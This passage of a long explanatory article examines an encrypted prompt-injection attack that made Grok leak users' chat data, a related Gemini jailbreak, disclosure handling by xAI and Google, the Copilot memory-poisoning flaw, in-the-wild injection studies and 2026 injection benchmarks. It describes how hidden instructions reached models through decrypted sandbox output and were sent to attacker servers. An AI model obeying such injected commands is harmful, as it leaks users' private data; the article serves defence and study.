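Adversa's attack isn't an instance of the theorem either. A time-lock puzzle defeats a filter by requiring more computation than the filter has available, whereas AES decryption with a known key requires little, and a filter that could run code could have done it. The theorem does imply that adding this ability would not make a fast filter secure in general. It leaves open whether filters with access to a model's internal activity could do better. It also doesn't cover limits on what an agent may do, since it concerns only whether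 a filter can recognize harmful text.

### Does Gödel's theorem apply to guardrails?

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, argues for a broader limit on guardrails. NIST announced in June 2026 that the work proves there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts".

Part of the argument is informal. Language is ambiguous, and a question about how people break into banks' encryption systems could come from a historian, a cryptography student or a thief. A harmful request can be phrased in endless ways, but any set of rules is finite. This is a persuasive explanation of why guardrails keep failing, although a single rule can cover infinitely many cases, as a rule against all ciphertext would.

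The formal part adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's later version of the incompleteness theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It starts from the set of prompts that a policy blocks, which is infinite because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless words. For any large number *n*, the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits" must be true of infinitely many blocked prompts, because there are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer.

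Suppose a checker could prove the statement for at least one of them. Someone could then write a program that searches all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it finds a prompt with such a proof, and outputs that prompt. The program needs about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, plus a fixed amount for the search, so for large *n* it is much shorter than *n* bits. Yet it outputs a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't prove the statement for any prompt, even though it is often true.

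Vassilev's conclusion that some hostile prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the theorem. The unprovable statements are about the length of the programs that can output a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful or whether a guardrail would stop it. The proof takes its prompts from the set that the policy already blocks. The theorem applies even to a guardrail that blocks everything, because facts about program length remain unprovable, yet no prompt can get past such a guardrail. Ball and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the filter to accept harmless prompts, a condition that Vassilev's theorem lacks.

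Vassilev also gives a version of the proof for real models, which accept only a limited amount of text. In one branch, the chosen statement is false, and the proof counts the checker's inability to prove it as confirmation of a theorem, even though that theorem is about unprovable truths. Because input length is limited, a complete list of acceptable prompts would in principle settle every case, but the list would be too large to be practical. A context window of one million tokens, with 100,000 possible tokens at each position, allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different inputs. Vassilev is right that nobody can test them all, but this follows from the number of inputs and doesn't require Gödel's theorem.

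An older theorem seems to fit agents better. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Later work extended this to nearly every question about what a program will do. If an agent can run any program on a web page, then no filter can always predict *g*(*x*) by inspecting the code. But real sandboxes can stop programs after a time limit, and a filter with enough computing power could run the same program for the same length of time and look at the result. With such limits, whether the filter can predict the result depends on its resources, which brings the question back to the gap that Ball and colleagues study.

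NIST's practical advice is sound even though the proof doesn't establish its headline claim. Attackers have repeatedly found new ways around guardrails, so a company that tests its filters once and then leaves them alone is taking a risk. Vassilev notes that the proof doesn't show attackers how to build an attack, and that defenders can still make successful attacks rarer and more expensive.

### Is the weakness "fundamental"?

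SC Media itself wrote that the attack exploits a "fundamental weakness in how AI models process information", but its short item doesn't explain why the weakness is fundamental. Ars Technica argues that LLMs can't solve the root causes of prompt injection, so developers are left with guardrails. Adversa tells defenders that they don't need to fix the problem in the model, because every control that limits the attack belongs in the harness.

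These positions can be reconciled, because Ars Technica is describing the origin of the fault and Adversa is describing where to contain its effects. Containment can prevent harm even if nobody knows how to fix the fault itself.

The filter missed the instructions because it couldn't run a computation that takes little computing power, and that limit was an engineering choice. The lack of separation between instructions and data is harder to fix because it comes from the way current language models calculate their output, which no patch to a filter will change. But none of the theorems shows that every possible AI system must have this flaw. If "fundamental" means mathematically unavoidable, it is more accurate to call the weakness "unsolved in current designs".

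The leak itself depended on decisions by xAI. According to Adversa, xAI's framework let text from an untrusted page trigger a tool with internet access, allowed private data into the outgoing request, and had no effective barrier or consent request on that route. The Grok scenario didn't work on Gemini because Gemini's sandbox couldn't reach outside websites. This difference supports Adversa's view of the remedy, regardless of the company's interest in selling tools for the harness. It also shows that Ars Technica is too pessimistic when it says developers can only respond with guardrails that flag suspicious instructions.

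Adversa's advice fits its second demonstration less well. In the Gemini jailbreak, the harm was the text the model wrote for the user who asked for it. Gemini didn't need to send data anywhere or use a privileged account, so tighter permissions for outgoing requests would not have helped. Preventing that kind of failure still depends largely on the model's training and on filters that can examine its output.

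Some models resisted the attack, which suggests the weakness isn't fundamental in the strongest sense, that a model must obey any instruction that reaches it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reportedly flagged an injection, and the attack's success rate on Gemini fell sharply over the summer, although Adversa doesn't know whether new filters, a new model version or both were responsible. Models can evidently get better at resisting, but a low success rate is weaker protection than a parameterised query gives a database. If a model followed hidden instructions only 1% of the time, a malicious page that 1,000 people asked it to summarize would still succeed about ten times.

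## How was the flaw reported, and how did xAI and Google respond?

Adversa reported the Grok attack to xAI 78 days before publishing it. xAI acknowledged the report, but there is no public sign that it did anything more. Adversa never reported the Gemini jailbreak to Google.

### From first report to publication

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| March | Utevsky publishes earlier work on the technique | – |
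| 3 June | Adversa reports the Grok attack to xAI, directly and through HackerOne | 0 |
| Date not public | xAI acknowledges the report but gives no timetable for a fix | – |
| 4 August | Adversa contacts xAI again and gets no reply | 62 |
| 10 August | Adversa makes another attempt and gets no reply | 68 |
| 19 August | The attack still works on Grok | 77 |
| 20 August | Adversa publishes its findings without the working payloads | 78 |

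HackerOne runs bug bounty programs, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. It keeps a dated record of each report, so xAI could easily disprove Adversa's dates if they were wrong. SecurityWeek writes that the researchers received no response, but Adversa says xAI acknowledged the June report and left only the August messages unanswered. The acknowledgement contained no specifics and may have only confirmed that the report had arrived.

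Only Adversa's account is public, since SpaceX, which owns xAI, did not respond to The Register. xAI may have been working on a fix or may have considered the leak minor, but it hasn't said so.

The technique was already partly public before August. Utevsky had reported success against Gemini in a March publication, and anyone who read it could have tried something similar on other assistants. The main detail Adversa kept confidential over the summer was that the technique could make Grok leak a user's data.

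### Has xAI fixed the flaw?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published fix, CVE number or public statement from xAI. When Adversa's research came out, Cyber Security News' *Grok Zero-Click Attack Steals Chat Data Using Encrypted Prompt Injection* (2026) reported finding none of these, and no reports of abuse.

A CVE number is a public identifier for a software flaw. It helps customers check whether they have installed the right patch, so it is less useful for a service like Grok, which runs on the company's own servers. Companies sometimes assign one anyway, including for prompt injections. In June 2025, Microsoft assigned one to EchoLeak, which let an email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data. The lack of a number for the Grok attack is therefore weak evidence of how serious it is.

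Grok may no longer be vulnerable, even though xAI hasn't announced a fix. xAI can change Grok at any time without telling anyone, and a new model or filter could stop the attack by accident. Something like this may have happened with the data leak that Rehberger reported in 2024. According to Embrace The Red, the first demonstration stopped working after a few weeks, and Rehberger couldn't tell whether xAI had tried to fix the flaw or had changed the app for other reasons. Rehberger then found a way around the change.

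Adversa last reported success with the attack more than three months ago, and it is not known whether the attack still works. xAI could settle the question with a short statement.

### How xAI has handled other reports

In 2024 xAI closed all of Rehberger's reports as "Informational", in effect deciding that no fix was needed. But after Embrace The Red published the reports, xAI partly blocked the leak within about two days.

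Two sets of findings from November 2026 also concern Grok. The security company Profero reported on 24 August that one injected command could give an attacker control of the server behind Grok's autonomous agents, and the flaw was still open more than 75 days and 240 updates later, according to *שלושה מחקרים ישראליים, שורה של מחדלים* (קאהאן, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet. The security company Claroc found that anyone could access 35,578 apps built with Grok without signing in. xAI, by then renamed SpaceXSI, took down the 24 apps that its own staff and X's had made but not those of other users, according to The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026).

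Profero filed its prompt injection report four days after Adversa went public. The publicity in August doesn't seem to have made xAI deal with Profero's report any faster.

xAI can act fast, though. In mid-July, about six weeks after Adversa's first report, a researcher found that the Grok Build coding assistant was uploading entire code repositories to xAI's cloud storage. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that the company promised to delete the data. That problem was easier to deal with in one respect, because xAI held the data and could erase it, whereas Adversa's attack sends data to an attacker's server, where xAI can't delete it.

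These cases are too biased a sample to show that xAI simply ignores private reports and responds to bad press, because a researcher whose report leads to a quick, quiet fix has less reason to write about it. Still, three reports of prompt injection in two years, from three unrelated sources, describe much the same experience.

OpenAI and Google have fixed or mitigated comparable flaws. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes a flaw in ChatGPT's preview of web code that let attackers use crafted content to steal chat data despite Lockdown Mode, a setting with extra restrictions. OpenAI has patched it. Google mitigated several ways of hijacking Gemini through notifications from ordinary messaging apps after the security company SafeBreach disclosed them privately. Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver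 a Gemini Hijack* (2026) presents that research as a sequel to SafeBreach's earlier attacks through calendar invitations. The new attacks got past the defences Google had added since the earlier ones, so a fix for one prompt injection may not last.

### Was it right to publish an unfixed flaw?

Most security researchers follow some form of coordinated disclosure. They report the flaw to the company privately and withhold the details while the company prepares a fix, and then both publish. They usually set a deadline too, because otherwise a company could keep a flaw secret for years by never fixing it.

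The best-known deadline is 90 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has applied it since 2014. If the company releases a fix in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing details, so that users can install the update. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University allows 45 days. None of these periods is a legal requirement.

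Adversa published 78 days after reporting the flaw, 12 days before Project Zero's 90-day deadline and 33 days after CERT's 45-day one. A shorter deadline is arguably reasonable for a service like Grok, because a change on xAI's servers reaches everyone at once, whereas makers of ordinary software have to test a patch on many kinds of computer and then wait for users to install it. xAI could also have stopped this leak without solving prompt injection, by having Grok ask the user before opening an address that contained their private data.

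The harder question is whether to publish at all while the attack still works. Suppose that a flaw causes harm at a rate *r* per week while it stays secret and at a rate *s* per week after publication. If the company would take *T* weeks to fix a secret flaw and *U* weeks to fix a public one, publication reduces the total harm when:

*s* × *U* < *r* × *T*

If publication triples the weekly harm, for instance, it is worthwhile only if the fix comes in less than a third of the time. Rehberger's case fits this condition well, since xAI did more in the two days after publication than in weeks of correspondence. Adversa's case so far doesn't, since more than 15 weeks have passed without a visible fix, and it is hard to argue that publication made *U* short.

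The argument for publishing then depends on *s*, which isn't necessarily larger than *r*. Publication informs attackers, but it also lets people protect themselves. Grok users could be more careful about which pages they asked it to summarize. More importantly, Adversa had reproduced the attack against a coding agent, so the weakness wasn't confined to xAI's product. Developers of other agents couldn't have learned about it from a private HackerOne ticket, and some could add protections without waiting for xAI.

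On the other hand, the warning reaches only a small fraction of Grok's users, since most don't read security blogs, while a single attacker who reads it can target many of them. Withholding the payloads reduces this danger, but probably not by much, because Adversa AI's post still explains how the attack works. A skilled attacker would lose some time but would know what to build.

On balance, publication seems justified. xAI had 11 weeks and three messages, and it gave Adversa no date to wait for. However, waiting another 12 days would have done little harm and made the decision harder to criticise. Adversa could also have published a shorter warning that named the risk to Grok users but left out most of the mechanism. That would have helped ordinary users almost as much, but it would have been less useful to other developers and, no doubt, for Adversa's marketing.

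### Why Adversa did not tell Google

Adversa AI says it didn't disclose the attack to Google because jailbreaks are outside the scope of Google's vulnerability disclosure program. That scope determines which reports Google will assess and perhaps pay for, but researchers can still email the company about other flaws. SecurityWeek therefore overstates the restriction when it says Adversa's researchers "could not" tell Google.

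Adversa is right about Google's rules. The criteria for AI products that Google published in October 2023 excluded jailbreaks in which people generate forbidden content in their own sessions. Google kept the exclusion when it opened a separate bounty program for AI in October 2025, and asked researchers to report such problems through the feedback tools in its products. The leaked system prompt probably would not have qualified either, because the 2023 criteria covered such leaks only if the prompt contained sensitive information, and this one was already public.

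Google treats data theft differently, so it too distinguishes between attacks roughly by who is harmed. Its 2025 program covers attacks that leak a victim's private data or make an assistant take actions the victim didn't authorise, including by indirect prompt injection. If the Grok demonstration had worked on Gemini, Adversa could have reported it in the normal way.

Adversa knew in June that encrypted instructions could get past Gemini's safeguards and that the same approach led to data theft on another assistant. Google would surely have wanted to know that before connecting Gemini's code runner to anything new. The rules gave Adversa little incentive to tell Google, but an informal message would have taken almost no effort.

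Google may still have learned of the flaw from Utevsky's March publication and acted on it, which might partly explain why the attack became less successful against Gemini. Google doesn't appear to have commented.

### How other companies define the scope

OpenAI similarly excluded jailbreaks and other problems with what its models write when it opened its security bounty in April 2023. It has since made exceptions for the most dangerous subjects. In 2025 it offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get a model to answer a set of forbidden questions about biology. Anthropic has gone further, paying selected researchers since 2024 for universal jailbreaks in areas such as biological and chemical weapons, with rewards of up to $25,000 in 2025.

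It isn't clear that Adversa's Gemini jailbreak would have met either standard. Incendiary weapons are a serious subject, but the two companies' rewards didn't cover them, and Adversa didn't show that the method worked across a long list of questions.

xAI's decisions on particular reports are more revealing than a list of exclusions. In 2024 it told Rehberger that the leak of a user's chat messages had no practical impact. Google's program would treat such a leak as a vulnerability, and OpenAI patched the similar one in ChatGPT. xAI hasn't said publicly whether it considers Adversa's report in scope. If it still applies the standard of 2024, that could explain the silence.

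### Should jailbreaks count as security flaws?

The first argument against treating a jailbreak as a security flaw is that it has no victim. A conventional flaw lets someone reach another person's data or controls, whereas jailbreaking a chatbot only produces text in the user's own window, and much of that text may be available in a library. Judging the harm therefore takes a chemist or a biologist more than a security engineer.

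Jailbreaks are also difficult to fix one at a time. In an ordinary program, an engineer can usually fix the faulty line and confirm that the attack has stopped. A jailbreak may work on four attempts out of ten, fail after an unrelated update, and return when someone changes a few words. A company that paid for every one would receive an enormous number of reports, many of them slight variations, and its staff would have less time for flaws that expose users. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 for a similar reason, after a flood of worthless reports written with AI.

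Supporters of including jailbreaks reply that a company sets a security boundary when it advertises safeguards, and that bypassing them is a breach even if the attacker owns the account. They can also point out that if a developer has no good channel for such reports, other people may learn the details first. 0DIN's *X.ai Grok 2/3 Guardrail Jailbreak via "Chaotic Formatting" Tactic*, an entry in a commercial threat feed, classifies a jailbreak of two older Grok models as a vulnerability and offers the full prompts to paying customers.

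A better argument, supported by Adversa's research, is that a jailbreak can reveal a weakness in a system before anyone has used it against a victim. The Gemini result depended on a particular route around the filters, through the code sandbox. Engineers can examine and restrict that route, which they can't do with an endless supply of clever phrasings. The harm from it depends on what else the developer connects to the assistant. If an assistant that can only write text is later allowed to read email, a jailbreak that seemed harmless would give an attacker part of what they need to steal data.

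Bounty programs could judge a report by what the developer can learn from it as well as by who was harmed. A new wording that gets one forbidden answer can go to the feedback form, as Google prefers, but a method that gets past a whole layer of protection deserves a proper assessment, whether or not the developer pays for the report. By that standard, Google should have had a way to assess Adversa's report.

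## How much danger did it pose to users?

A successful attack could give a stranger everything a person had typed into one Grok conversation. But it worked only in certain circumstances, and Smith had found no report of a real victim by 23 August, three days after Adversa published.

### What had to happen before anyone lost data

The attack required an assistant that could read web pages, run code and contact outside addresses, as Grok's web version could. An attacker also had to prepare a page and get someone to ask Grok about it, and the conversation had to contain something worth stealing.

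Many Grok users never met these conditions. The danger came from asking Grok to read the page. As Smith points out, the demonstration didn't show that anyone could lose data by visiting grok.com, asking an ordinary question or viewing the page in a normal browser.

For people who did ask, what an attacker could get depended on what they had already typed. Someone who opened a new chat just to summarize the page would reveal little more than their name, rough location and subscription tier. If a user had spent an hour in the same chat asking about a diagnosis, the attacker would get those questions too, along with the user's name, and could use them for blackmail or to write a convincing fake email from a clinic.

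If 1,000 people asked Grok to summarize a page the attacker had prepared, the attack would cause about 400 leaks at the reported success rate. The attacker's main difficulty would be getting that many people to ask.

### What "zero-click" means here

Adversa AI uses "zero-click" to mean that the user doesn't have to do anything more after asking about the page. The term fits some other attacks better, such as EchoLeak, the 2025 Copilot flaw. An attacker using EchoLeak could start with just an email address, and the victim only had to receive an email and later ask Copilot an ordinary work question. In Adversa's attack, the attacker had to interest the victim in a particular page, which takes more effort and fails more often.

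Still, having to ask for a summary, the step that Adversa doesn't count, gives users little protection. People often ask for a summary because they don't want to read the page, so they are unlikely to inspect it first. Even if they did, they probably wouldn't spot the attack, since the page in the demonstration looked ordinary. A careful user could avoid the attack by not asking for summaries of unfamiliar pages.

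### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warned against building a system that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Each is useful by itself, and Willison notes that access to private data is one of the most common reasons for giving a model tools. An agent with all three can leak data whenever an injection succeeds, but removing any one prevents the theft even if the model obeys the attacker.

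Grok could access private data, read untrusted content on the web page, and send data out by opening a web address. The private data was only the conversation and a few account details, so the warning about combining these three abilities applies even to an agent with access to little private data.

Gemini's chat site lacked the third capability because its code runner couldn't reach outside websites. Gemini models can still be vulnerable to data theft in other products, because the product around the model determines whether all three capabilities are present. Antigravity, Google's coding environment, gave Gemini access to a developer's files and a web browser. Willison describes a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor in which a malicious web page disguised as a technical guide got Gemini to collect credentials and code there and send them to an outside site.

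This kind of attack could probably do the most damage against coding agents. A stolen chat history can embarrass or harm a user, but an access key stolen from a coding agent lets the attacker into other systems until someone revokes it, and those systems may hold the data of thousands of customers. Adversa's report that the attack also worked on a coding agent is therefore arguably more worrying than the Grok leak, though there is less evidence for it.

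The trifecta is a test only for data theft. An agent that can't send data out could still delete files or give its user false information. Having all three capabilities also doesn't mean that every attack will succeed, as Grok's 12 failures show.

### The Copilot password leak

Two days before Adversa's post, the data security company Varonis disclosed a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot. Ars Technica connected the two cases. The outcomes were similar, but the Copilot attack began when the victim followed a link and didn't depend on encrypted instructions.

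Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes the flaw it reports as "one-click", although following a link takes less effort than making the request that Adversa's "zero-click" attack needed. The two companies count different things, so their labels aren't a sound basis for ranking the attacks.

The possible loss was much larger with Copilot than with Grok. A user could connect Copilot to Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar, and an attacker could then search all of them. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a readable password. The Grok attack could reach a password only if the user had typed it into the conversation.

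Varonis also found that an attacker could add instructions to Copilot's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. The instructions survived a password change. According to United Nations University, the only reliable way to remove them is to review and reset the memory by hand. Microsoft says customers don't need to do anything to resolve the vulnerability. That presumably applies only to the flaw itself, so anyone who followed a suspicious link before the fix should still check Copilot's memory.

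Reports disagree about which product the attack affected. Ars Technica names Microsoft 365 Copilot for enterprise, but Varonis names Copilot Personal, and United Nations University adds that the attack did not affect the enterprise version. Varonis' account is the most reliable because its researchers ran the tests. Ars Technica's mistake is understandable, since Varonis also writes of data leaving "enterprises" and had found a separate flaw in the enterprise product earlier in the year.

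Microsoft released a fix for the Copilot flaw on 18 August, about eight months after Varonis reported it, and Varonis had seen no evidence that criminals used it. The Copilot flaw was more serious than the Grok flaw and exposed more data, but only the Grok flaw still worked when both stories appeared.

### Have real attackers used it?

The lack of reported abuse in August 2026 is only weak evidence that criminals weren't using the attack, because a victim would see an ordinary summary and have little reason to complain. Suppose someone thought at the outset that there was a 10% chance of criminal use, and that any such use had a 20% chance of becoming public. After hearing nothing, they should lower their estimate only to about 8%:

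(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 0.08

If criminal use had a 90% chance of becoming public, the same lack of reports would lower the estimate to about 1%. These figures are only illustrative, but the estimate depends heavily on the chance of detection. xAI is in the best position to improve it, by searching its records for conversations in which Grok decrypted part of a web page and then contacted an unfamiliar address.

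Two larger studies provide evidence about attackers in general. In April 2026, Google reported on a search for prompt injections on the public web. The team searched Common Crawl, an archive whose monthly snapshots each contain 2–3 billion pages, for typical phrases such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Gemini then classified the matching pages, and people checked the results.

Most of the matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, and text meant to keep AI agents away from a site. A small number tried to steal data, but these were crude, and Google's example was a website author's experiment. Others told agents to delete the user's files, which Google thought unlikely to work.

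Google reported that the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If that pace continued for a year, the number would triple (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.0). However, Google doesn't give the underlying counts, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, partly because AI agents are making them cheaper to run.

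Google's search could easily have missed a page like Adversa's. Google looked for readable phrases, so it could not have found instructions inside ciphertext. The last snapshot it searched was from February, a month before Utevsky first published on the technique, and the search left out most social media. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published evidence of real injections in the same week, so Google's findings are not the only evidence of the general trend.

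The other study looked at what criminals type into their own AI tools. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, examined prompt logs and related files from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers had exposed these files online by accident. One case contained five sessions from a bulk email operation, and another contained 64 sessions in which a Portuguese-speaking operator tested websites for weaknesses.

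The hackers in these logs usually just claimed to have permission for what they were doing, and the model often complied. Talos found no sophisticated encoding. When one model refused, its user switched to another without those restrictions and finished the work.

These findings apply mainly to the Gemini jailbreak. A criminal who can get help by telling a simple lie has little reason to use encryption, so the jailbreak probably added little to what criminals could already do. The logs reveal much less about the Grok attack, because they record people using their own assistants rather than attacking someone else's. The logs also come from hackers careless enough to leave them exposed, and more skilled groups may work differently.

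There is clearer evidence that criminals want what a leaking coding agent could give away, even if nobody has caught them using Adversa's technique. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes a Google report of 8 September on a group that collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. The report also covers malware that hides files in the project folders of coding assistants.

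### What the OECD entry certifies

The OECD incident monitor lists the Grok attack as an "AI incident" and describes the harm as "actual and ongoing". Both the label and the explanation are marked as AI-generated, so the entry is not official confirmation that people lost data.

According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service supplies the monitor with about 1,000 AI-related events a day. Language models sort these into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, and another model writes each entry's summary from three of the news articles. The OECD doesn't independently verify the information, and the entries don't represent its official views.

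The "incident" label also seems wrong by the OECD's definitions. The OECD defines an incident as an event that has caused actual harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to harm. Adversa ran a controlled test, so "hazard" fits better unless a real victim comes forward. The models that assign these labels work from news coverage, and headlines that Grok "exfiltrates user data" could easily suggest an ongoing theft.

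The monitor's entry is good evidence that news outlets covered the attack, but it shows little else. A count of the monitor's incidents is a poor measure of harm from AI if many of them are demonstrations like this one.

### What users and organisations can do

Users have little control over whether Grok can contact outside addresses, so their best options are to limit the private data in a conversation and the untrusted pages they bring into it.

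Arntz advises people not to paste passwords, recovery codes or sensitive financial, health and work details into AI chats unless they understand how the service will handle them. Starting a new conversation before asking about an unfamiliar page is simpler and keeps earlier prompts out of reach, though Grok may still have the user's name and location. xAI's Private Chat setting doesn't replace these precautions because, according to Smith, it reduces the data kept in the account but can't undo a request that has already reached another server.

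Users can keep untrusted content away from the agent by reading unfamiliar pages in a normal browser. They lose the convenience of a summary, so this makes most sense when the link came from a stranger or the conversation already contains something confidential.

Disconnecting email, cloud storage and code repositories that the assistant doesn't need also reduces the private data an attacker can reach. This matters more than the choice of assistant, as the Copilot case shows, because an assistant connected to an inbox can leak years of messages, including other people's.

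Some of Arntz's other suggestions would help less here. One is to be suspicious if an assistant asks to decrypt something or open a new link during an ordinary task, but Grok didn't ask. Another is to run anti-malware software, which Arntz's employer, Malwarebytes, sells. But Grok runs on xAI's servers, so software on the user's computer would be unlikely to detect the data leaving.

Anyone who suspects that a page has triggered a leak should not ask the assistant to read the page again. Smith recommends saving the page's address, the conversation's identifier and the time, and then listing what the conversation contained. The user should replace any password or access key on that list from a separate session, and report the case to xAI. Changing the Grok password or deleting the conversation, which can take up to 30 days, does nothing about the data already sent.

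Varonis recommends that organisations review which services each assistant can reach and treat the assistant like an employee with broad access to data. Coding agents deserve attention first. Keeping long-lived credentials out of the folders they work in removes the most valuable private data from their reach. If an agent needs a key, one that expires within hours and opens only one system limits what a thief can do with it. An organisation that runs its own agents can also stop them sending data to an attacker by restricting the addresses they may contact. It can't do that for employees who use Grok or Copilot through a personal account, so it needs a clear rule about which company data they may put there.

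## Can models and filters learn to catch such attacks?

Only developers can make the attack less likely to succeed, though users can limit what it would expose. The best model in a standard 2026 test ignored nearly all the hidden instructions. Results were much worse when the attacker had practised on the test scenarios, so a developer who relies only on recognizing attacks takes a considerable risk.

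### Teaching a model to rank instructions

In 2024, OpenAI's researchers described how they trained a model to follow an Instruction Hierarchy, which puts the developer first, then the user, then tools. They used examples in which instructions from these sources either agreed or conflicted. For instance, a shop's bot should follow a customer's request to reply in Spanish, because it fits the shop's rules, but ignore a request to forget those rules.

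To train a model against indirect injection, a developer can start with an ordinary task, such as summarizing the article about heating bills, and a good answer to it, *y*. The developer then inserts a command into the article and trains the model to give the same answer anyway. If *s* is the system prompt, *u* the user's request, *x* the article and *a* the inserted command, training raises this probability:

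P(*y* | *s*, *u*, *x* + *a*)

The model still reads the command but learns not to change its answer because of it. With enough varied examples, it should also ignore commands it has never seen. OpenAI's team found that resistance carried over to some kinds of attack they had left out of training.

How well this works on decrypted text probably depends on where the training examples put their commands. If nearly all the commands are in web pages and emails, the model may learn to reject commands there but do so less reliably in output from its own sandbox. That would fit Adversa's account of the Grok leak, though only xAI knows what Grok's training contained. The obvious remedy is to add training examples with commands in program output, especially output derived from a web page.

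A rule against following any instruction in a tool result would be easier to teach, but it would make agents much less useful. People ask agents to follow installation steps on a web page or work through a to-do list in an email. Such a request gives the page or email some authority, but only for that task. The model has to judge whether each step is part of the task, and some cases would be hard even for a careful person.

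### What the 2026 tests found

Developers publish test results in system cards, reports that accompany new models. Anthropic gave detailed figures on prompt injection in its card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026. Some of these figures come from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI developers. Participants in public competitions wrote the attacks, and Gray Swan kept 1,804 that tended to work on more than one model. They cover 37 scenarios, in which a successful attack makes an agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data or making a payment.

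Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time when the attacker had one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15 attempts. With 15 attempts, the success rate was 9.2% against the best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% against most of the rest. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but Gray Swan ran the test. Gray Swan also tested Anthropic's models without their special safeguards against injection, while the other companies' models may have had theirs.

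Scores from different editions of the benchmark are hard to compare. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a 15-attempt rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, from the card published with that model. The September card gives 4.8%. The benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks between the two cards, so the rate probably rose because the attacks got harder, not because the model got worse.

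The headline of that article refers to a separate test, in which no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. This is a good result, but "solved" is a strong claim to base on it, since zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a success rate of nearly 3%. In September Anthropic reported on a set of 110 browser scenarios, where attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in seven with the safeguards off and in none with them on.

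Anthropic also uses Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks by trial and error, because a fixed set of attacks can't test how a model copes with an attacker who learns from failure. For the coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against the newer ones. Gray Swan later built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

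| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Scenarios × attempts | Successful attempts, extra safeguards off | Successful attempts, extra safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original Shade | 40 × 200 | 9.26% (in 31 scenarios) | 2.05% (in 18) |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 40 × 200 | 56.87% (in 38) | 12.80% (in 36) |
| Operating a computer by its screen | 14 × 200 | 0.07% (in 2) | 0.07% (in 2) |
| Browsing, attacks first written for an older model | 110 × 10 | 2.64% (in 10) | 0% (in 0) |

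The extra safeguards are filters that inspect tool results and, for browsing, a second filter that can block dangerous actions.

Changing the attacker made an even bigger difference to Opus 5. With the safeguards off, the original Shade succeeded in 2.68% of its coding attempts and the stronger one in 90.93%. The first figure alone would have made Opus 5 look fairly safe. Research on defences generally has the same problem. *The attacker moves second* (Nasr et al., 2025), which Anthropic cites, found that stronger adaptive attacks could bypass published defences against both injections and jailbreaks.

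Anthropic regards the stronger test as a stress test that favours the attacker far more than real conditions do, because real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up and every failed attempt could expose them. That argument is fair for a company's private agent but less reassuring for a public assistant like Grok, where an attacker can open an account and practise on the same product the victims use.

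The stronger test also showed that a safeguard against one danger had increased another. Anthropic has a filter that looks for dangerous cybersecurity requests and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. During the test, it diverted about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests, and every successful attack was on the older model. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, though these weren't a random sample, so the result may overstate its resistance. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

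Anthropic has since released several more Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. Claude Haiku 5.5 is a cheaper model that can do coding work for larger ones, so a weakness in it could matter even to people who never choose it. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers but did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. Most of its remaining weakness on that benchmark was in operating a computer through its screen.

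OpenAI published results for GPT-5.6 in June 2026. The security vendor NeuralTrust reports that Sol, the most capable version, scored 1.000 against injections in connectors, which link a model to outside services, but 0.910 in function calling, where the model uses developer-defined tools. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, about one in eleven attacks succeeded in function calling. The scores can't be ranked against Anthropic's without knowing the number and strength of the attacks.

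Anthropic doesn't say whether any of its test attacks used encryption. Its figures measure resistance to injection in general, so a model that did well on them could still be vulnerable to the method Adversa used.

### Why a low average can still be unsafe

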